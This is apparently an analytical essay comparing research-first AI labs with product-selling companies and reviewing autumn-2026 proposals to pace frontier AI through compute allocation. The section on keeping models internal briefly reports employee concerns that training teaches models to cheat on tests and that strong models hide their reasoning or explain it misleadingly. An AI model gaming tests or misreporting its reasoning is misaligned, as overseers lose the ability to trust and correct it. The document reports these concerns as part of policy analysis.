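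The best evidence that LeCun's method improves with scale came from Meta, his former employer. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) at Meta's FAIR laboratory trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. As training compute rose, prediction errors fell smoothly and planning improved. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could handle tasks that involved moving objects.

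Reaching that threshold costs surprisingly little. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²² operations take about 7,000 hours and cost $14,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes the image network, failed experiments and years of robot recordings. Even so, AMI could afford thousands of times as much computation without a customer, so this method may run short of good data before AMI runs short of money.

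David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, registered Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025. By April 2026 it had no product but had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). Silver wants systems to learn mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, with little or no human data. In June Ineffable arranged to use Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). In September it gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

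Silver's company has yet to release a model. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly. Silver needs an equally reliable way for a system to practise in the rest of human knowledge. Reed raised the same difficulty about coding agents.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched Ndea in January 2025 to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. If each step of a program can be any of 100 operations, there are a trillion possible six-step programs, too many to test one by one. A neural network that narrows each step to the five most likely operations leaves only 15,625 programs, but it may discard the right one. Ndea has disclosed little about its funding or results, so the small program that Case and Danger wrote is better evidence of the promise of this kind of search.

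Jerry Tworek started Core Automation after leaving OpenAI in January 2026, and is working on continual learning, which he had wanted to study at OpenAI (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The Information reported that month that he hoped to raise $500 million to $1 billion. The company is too new to have shown much.

### DeepSeek

The strongest evidence for patient funding comes from DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in China in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that the company was not after quick profits and that money had never been its problem, but getting advanced chips was.

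DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly a seventieth of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. The $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged. If the final run used the same share of research compute as final runs did at Z.ai or MiniMax, DeepSeek's total research compute cost was $25 million to $45 million.

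Part of the saving came from the design of V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A few weeks later DeepSeek followed it with a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek was under hardly any commercial pressure, yet it had nearly caught up with one of the most commercial laboratories.

It was following, though. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, which spared DeepSeek some of the uncertainty. And its shelter has thinned since then. Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu estimated these annualised revenues, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of October 8, 2026:

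| Company | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| Anthropic | 65 |

Z.ai and MiniMax now have public shareholders who expect growth. DeepSeek, which put research first, earns about as much as they do. Its models also need very little computing power to run. According to the same newsletter, Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at once, but only 30 to 60 million running Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek probably pursued this efficiency more because chips were scarce than because customers wanted it.

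### Apple, Microsoft and Meta

Apple came closest to selling only features. In June 2024 it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of tools that rewrite text, summarise notifications and make small pictures. In January 2025 it suspended the summaries of news alerts because some were false. In March it delayed a new version of its assistant, Siri, that was supposed to find information across a person's messages and act inside other apps. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later explained that the first version had not been reliable enough.

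Apple wanted much of this to run on the phone, which protects privacy but limits the model's size. Its main on-device model had about 3 billion parameters. In 2025 Apple stored each one in two bits, so together they took up about 0.75 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A frontier model would be too large. Harder requests, the most general part of the assistant's work, needed a larger model, and in January 2026 Apple and its competitor Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini.

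Apple's capital expenditure in its 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, roughly 3% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent in 2025. Apple could have afforded to spend more, so it seems to have chosen not to compete at the frontier.

Microsoft put assistants called Copilots into its programming tools, search engine and office software. Most of these assistants ran on OpenAI's models. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. In November 2025, it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

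In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models that it had trained from scratch. It reported that one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 53% on a difficult programming test, close to the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A week later, Anthropic released the much stronger Claude Fable 5. Still, Microsoft had come close to the frontier about eight months after the restriction ended, without giving up its Copilots. The contract seems to explain its late start better than any distraction by features does.

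Meta fits the group badly, because it spent years trying to build frontier models as well. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun left soon afterwards.

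In spring 2026, Second Thoughts judged that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general model, and blamed dysfunction and leadership changes. Meta's AI work had apparently paid off in better-targeted advertising. At the end of 2025 Meta had roughly twice as many AI chips as Anthropic, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain its failure to produce such a model, though it was using many of those chips to select advertisements and videos.

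Meta has since moved toward an integrated system. Its personal agent, Muse, "exploded in popularity" in September 2026, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), and a small device dedicated to it was due in December. FAIR has shrunk, though RoboJEPA shows that it still does open research. But Mahmoud Assran, one of that paper's senior authors, has joined AMI, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026).

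### The comparison, and what confuses it

The table gives each company's position in late 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic for reference.

| Company | Main funding | Products | Best-known model or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, about $8 billion | None | Nothing public |
| AMI Labs | Investors, $1.03 billion | None | H-JEPA, 73% in a simulated maze |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Investors, $1.1 billion | None | No model released |
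| Ndea | Little disclosed | None known | No well-known model |
| Core Automation | Sought $0.5–1 billion | None known | No well-known model |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund, then also sales | Chatbot, paid access to models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Apple | Device sales | Apple Intelligence, Siri | Relies partly on Gemini |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Copilots | MAI-Thinking-1 |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse, features in its apps | Muse models |
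| OpenAI | Customers and investors | ChatGPT, Codex | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | Claude, Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Companies that sell general systems appear to have won easily, but their products may not be the reason, because founders who turn down products also tend to reject the standard method. LeCun, Silver and Chollet all think that language models are the wrong route, and Sutskever is looking for a different one. If AMI fails, the cause could be JEPA rather than the lack of customers. DeepSeek is the best case here for separating the effect of method from the effect of putting research ahead of revenue, because it had patient funding and used ordinary language models. It got closer to the frontier than any other firm that put research first, which suggests that the choice of method explains much of the gap, although one company is weak evidence.

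Compute differs just as widely. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts that Safe Superintelligence will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Customers helped pay for OpenAI's lead, so adjusting for compute would remove part of the effect of products on progress. Without that adjustment, however, the comparison would also attribute the advantage of OpenAI's earlier start to its products.

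Some new laboratories sell products, which allows a fairer comparison by age, but selling early has not brought Thinking Machines or Reflection AI to the frontier. Thinking Machines, founded in February 2025, has a model that debuted thirteenth of about a hundred on one index. Reflection AI, founded in 2024, released its first model in October 2026. It scored 30 on the same index, when fifth place required 54.

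FutureSearch's middle forecast for when each firm will have a frontier model is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, 2036 for Ineffable and 2039 for AMI. The first three dates are practically the same, given that the range for Safe Superintelligence alone runs from 2027 to 2039. The later dates are partly due to measuring progress with an index of language models, since a robot planner could improve enormously without appearing on it.

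FutureSearch concludes that anyone who funds these laboratories must be betting that language models will level off, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would reach superintelligence first. That fairly describes LeCun's position, but investors can have more modest reasons. They may expect a larger company to buy the laboratory, or want to fund a second method in case the first one fails.

The two groups are also not independent of each other. Nvidia, whose profits come largely from selling chips to commercial AI companies, has invested in Safe Superintelligence, AMI and Ineffable, and Alphabet has backed two of the three. If nobody had sold AI products, these laboratories would have struggled to raise billions without a product of their own. Companies that only add AI features also help fund general research. Apple reportedly agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, which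 is small compared with Google's spending but goes to a frontier laboratory.

The research-first laboratories may also just need more time. Safe Superintelligence is two and a half years old. At that age, OpenAI had just published its first GPT model, which few people outside the field noticed. AMI and Ineffable are about a year old. At one year, OpenAI had released practice environments for game-playing programs but no language model.

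## Proposals to slow AI by selling more and researching less, autumn 2026

Chollet and Cahn complained that commerce was delaying AGI. In the second half of 2026, some people who wanted to delay AGI proposed using commerce to do it. They reasoned that if serving customers takes chips away from researchers, a government could slow AI by making laboratories serve customers more.

In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed some tentative rules. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

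Companies would also have to publish their safety research, because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Nelson and Arrow thought this problem left the world with too little general research, and the AI Futures Project wants to create the same problem deliberately to discourage work on capabilities.

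### Keeping accounts of compute

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked out how outsiders could check such a rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. An entry for an experiment would record who started it, how many chip-hours it used, and its code and data. If an AI agent started the experiment, the entry would point to that agent. An entry for a customer's request would show the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the conversation feeds into training.

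The company would convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and people would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. An internal coding agent that speeds up training experiments would count as capabilities research, but the same agent would count as serving customers if an outside programmer paid for it.

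The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen eventually want these figures in companies' financial reports, or somewhere else with serious penalties for false statements.

In their illustration, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The 66% includes 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on. With pacing, research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The remaining 29% covers idle chips and uses such as safety research and checks for misuse.

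### A smaller share of a growing total

Suppose that the company starts with 100 units of compute and has four times as much a year later.

| Units of compute | Now | A year later, same shares | A year later, with pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66 | 264 | 80 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 76 | 204 |
| Everything else | 15 | 60 | 116 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 400 |

Even with pacing, capabilities research has about a fifth more compute than it started with, but 70% less than the 66 units it would have had without the rule. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, research reaches 66 units about ten months later and then grows as fast as before, so the delay stays at about ten months.

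The same percentages would shrink research compute at OpenAI but let it grow at Anthropic, because their growth rates differ. At OpenAI's estimated rate of threefold a year, research would get 60 units, a cut of 9%. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, it would get the 80 units in the table.

Revenue from the extra customers can also buy more chips. For research to have as much compute after one year as it would without pacing, total compute would have to grow about 13-fold instead of fourfold, which is hardly possible. But the revenue could matter over a longer period. If it raised the growth of total compute from fourfold to fivefold a year, research compute would catch up with the unpaced path in a little over five years.

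That is probably too fast, because prices would fall if every laboratory suddenly offered far more to customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI had already fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Chip production would also limit how long the laboratories could grow at that rate.

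Less compute doesn't slow progress in proportion, either. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. If a laboratory cuts its research share from x₀ to x, the period lasts T months:

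2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving the share gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. For Dean and Larsen's cut from 66% to 20%, the formula gives 25.3 months, a delay of about seven months.

The 18-month figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. Gan also takes the growth of compute as given, so the formula leaves out any chips bought with the extra revenue.

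The AI Futures Project also objects to fixed shares, including its own, because they provide most of the extra time early on, while models are relatively weak. It would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

Customer use can also help research more than a count of chips would show. Dean and Larsen count conversations as capabilities research if they feed into training, and the AI Futures Project would ban companies from training on customer data or buying data generated by outside AI systems. Neither rule would stop engineers from learning from customers' complaints, or customers from using coding agents for their own AI research.

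To stop research compute from growing, a government would need to limit the amount as well as the share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a hard cap on each company's total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. In the example, a cap at the original 66 units would limit research to a 16.5% share after one year and about 4% after two.

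Progress would still continue then, because researchers would keep finding methods that need less compute. The AI Futures Project expects some progress even in a complete pause, with every working chip used to serve customers. People would still find ways to run existing models with less compute, and companies might generate training data to use when the pause ended.

### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

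Anthropic's prospectus describes a business that depends on fast research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded that the core of Anthropic's plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI. Anthropic warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own and wants any such limits to apply across the industry.

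Anthropic's sales give it another reason to keep researching. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. A laboratory that cut its research to 20% while its rivals did not might soon have too few customers to use the chips it had freed.

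A rule that applied to every American laboratory would remove part of this problem. Customers may care more about having the best model available than a new one, so they would have less reason to switch if all the leading models were older. But they could still switch to models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that these are only about four months behind, and some are much cheaper. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American laboratories stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. As the gap closed, American laboratories would earn less from the sales that were supposed to replace their research.

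Anthropic has warned that under its own plan, models built by other models could inherit flaws that people would find hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Keeping the best model inside

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models, and others thought the problems could be solved.

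The two main worries were that training rewards models for passing tests, which can teach them to cheat, and that the strongest models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. One possible compromise, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to offer the models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Some employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

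It is unclear whether a laboratory would earn more by selling its best model or by using the chips for its own research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling the model would earn a profit of $1 billion a month, so using the chips for research for three months would give up $3 billion. Suppose also that the next model will earn $4 billion a month more than this one until rivals catch up. If rivals catch up on the same date either way, research earns more as long as it brings the next model forward by more than about three weeks.

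Selling the model may also help the rivals, who can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. If that let them catch up a month sooner, it would cost the laboratory $4 billion, more than it earned from the sales.

A laboratory still needs money while it waits. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover about three years of computing at the third-quarter 2026 rate, but only about 16 months if computing costs grew fourfold a year. Neither estimate includes salaries. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but it could not afford to stop selling products for long unless investors kept funding it.

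A laboratory can, however, sell one model and use a better one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, so the report doesn't show that it was holding the model back for profit, only that a strong model can be useful to a laboratory without becoming a product.

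A rule about shares of compute would not prevent this. A laboratory could run an older model for customers on 51% of its chips and use its best one for research on 20%. The AI Futures Project has therefore suggested allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. During either wait, the laboratory could not use the model to speed up its research, so it would have more reason to sell access to it, if the model was safe to release.

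### Why laboratories might race even if they expect to lose by it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race of this kind. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, describes AGI as systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. Being first is very valuable, but a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

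Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 10 if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. A firm certain to win would expect 6 − 8 = −2, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −8. If it joins two equal rivals, it has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects 2 − 8 = −6. It therefore joins, assuming that one more competitor doesn't change the risk.

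With these numbers, AGI is not worth winning if the risk exceeds one third. In the economists' model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows, which raises the risk. The critical market size is the number of firms beyond which AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it. Below that number, the race is dangerous but still worth winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race as a series of investment decisions, also finds conditions in which firms rush ahead despite expecting to lose.

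In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Once the number of firms exceeds the critical market size, extra resources also make AGI more dangerous.

The model doesn't include customers, but their payments would give firms more resources. It therefore predicts an earlier AGI if serving more customers makes laboratories richer and nothing limits their research. Dean and Larsen's proposal depends on keeping research limited while revenue comes in.

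The economists do find that one firm can slow its rivals if it commits convincingly to caution. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds less benefit from acting alone. In its model, three racing laboratories pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. The 69-month figure assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan does not count customer revenue among the prizes the laboratories are racing for.

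In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. It would not slow the race in Gan's model, because each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before.
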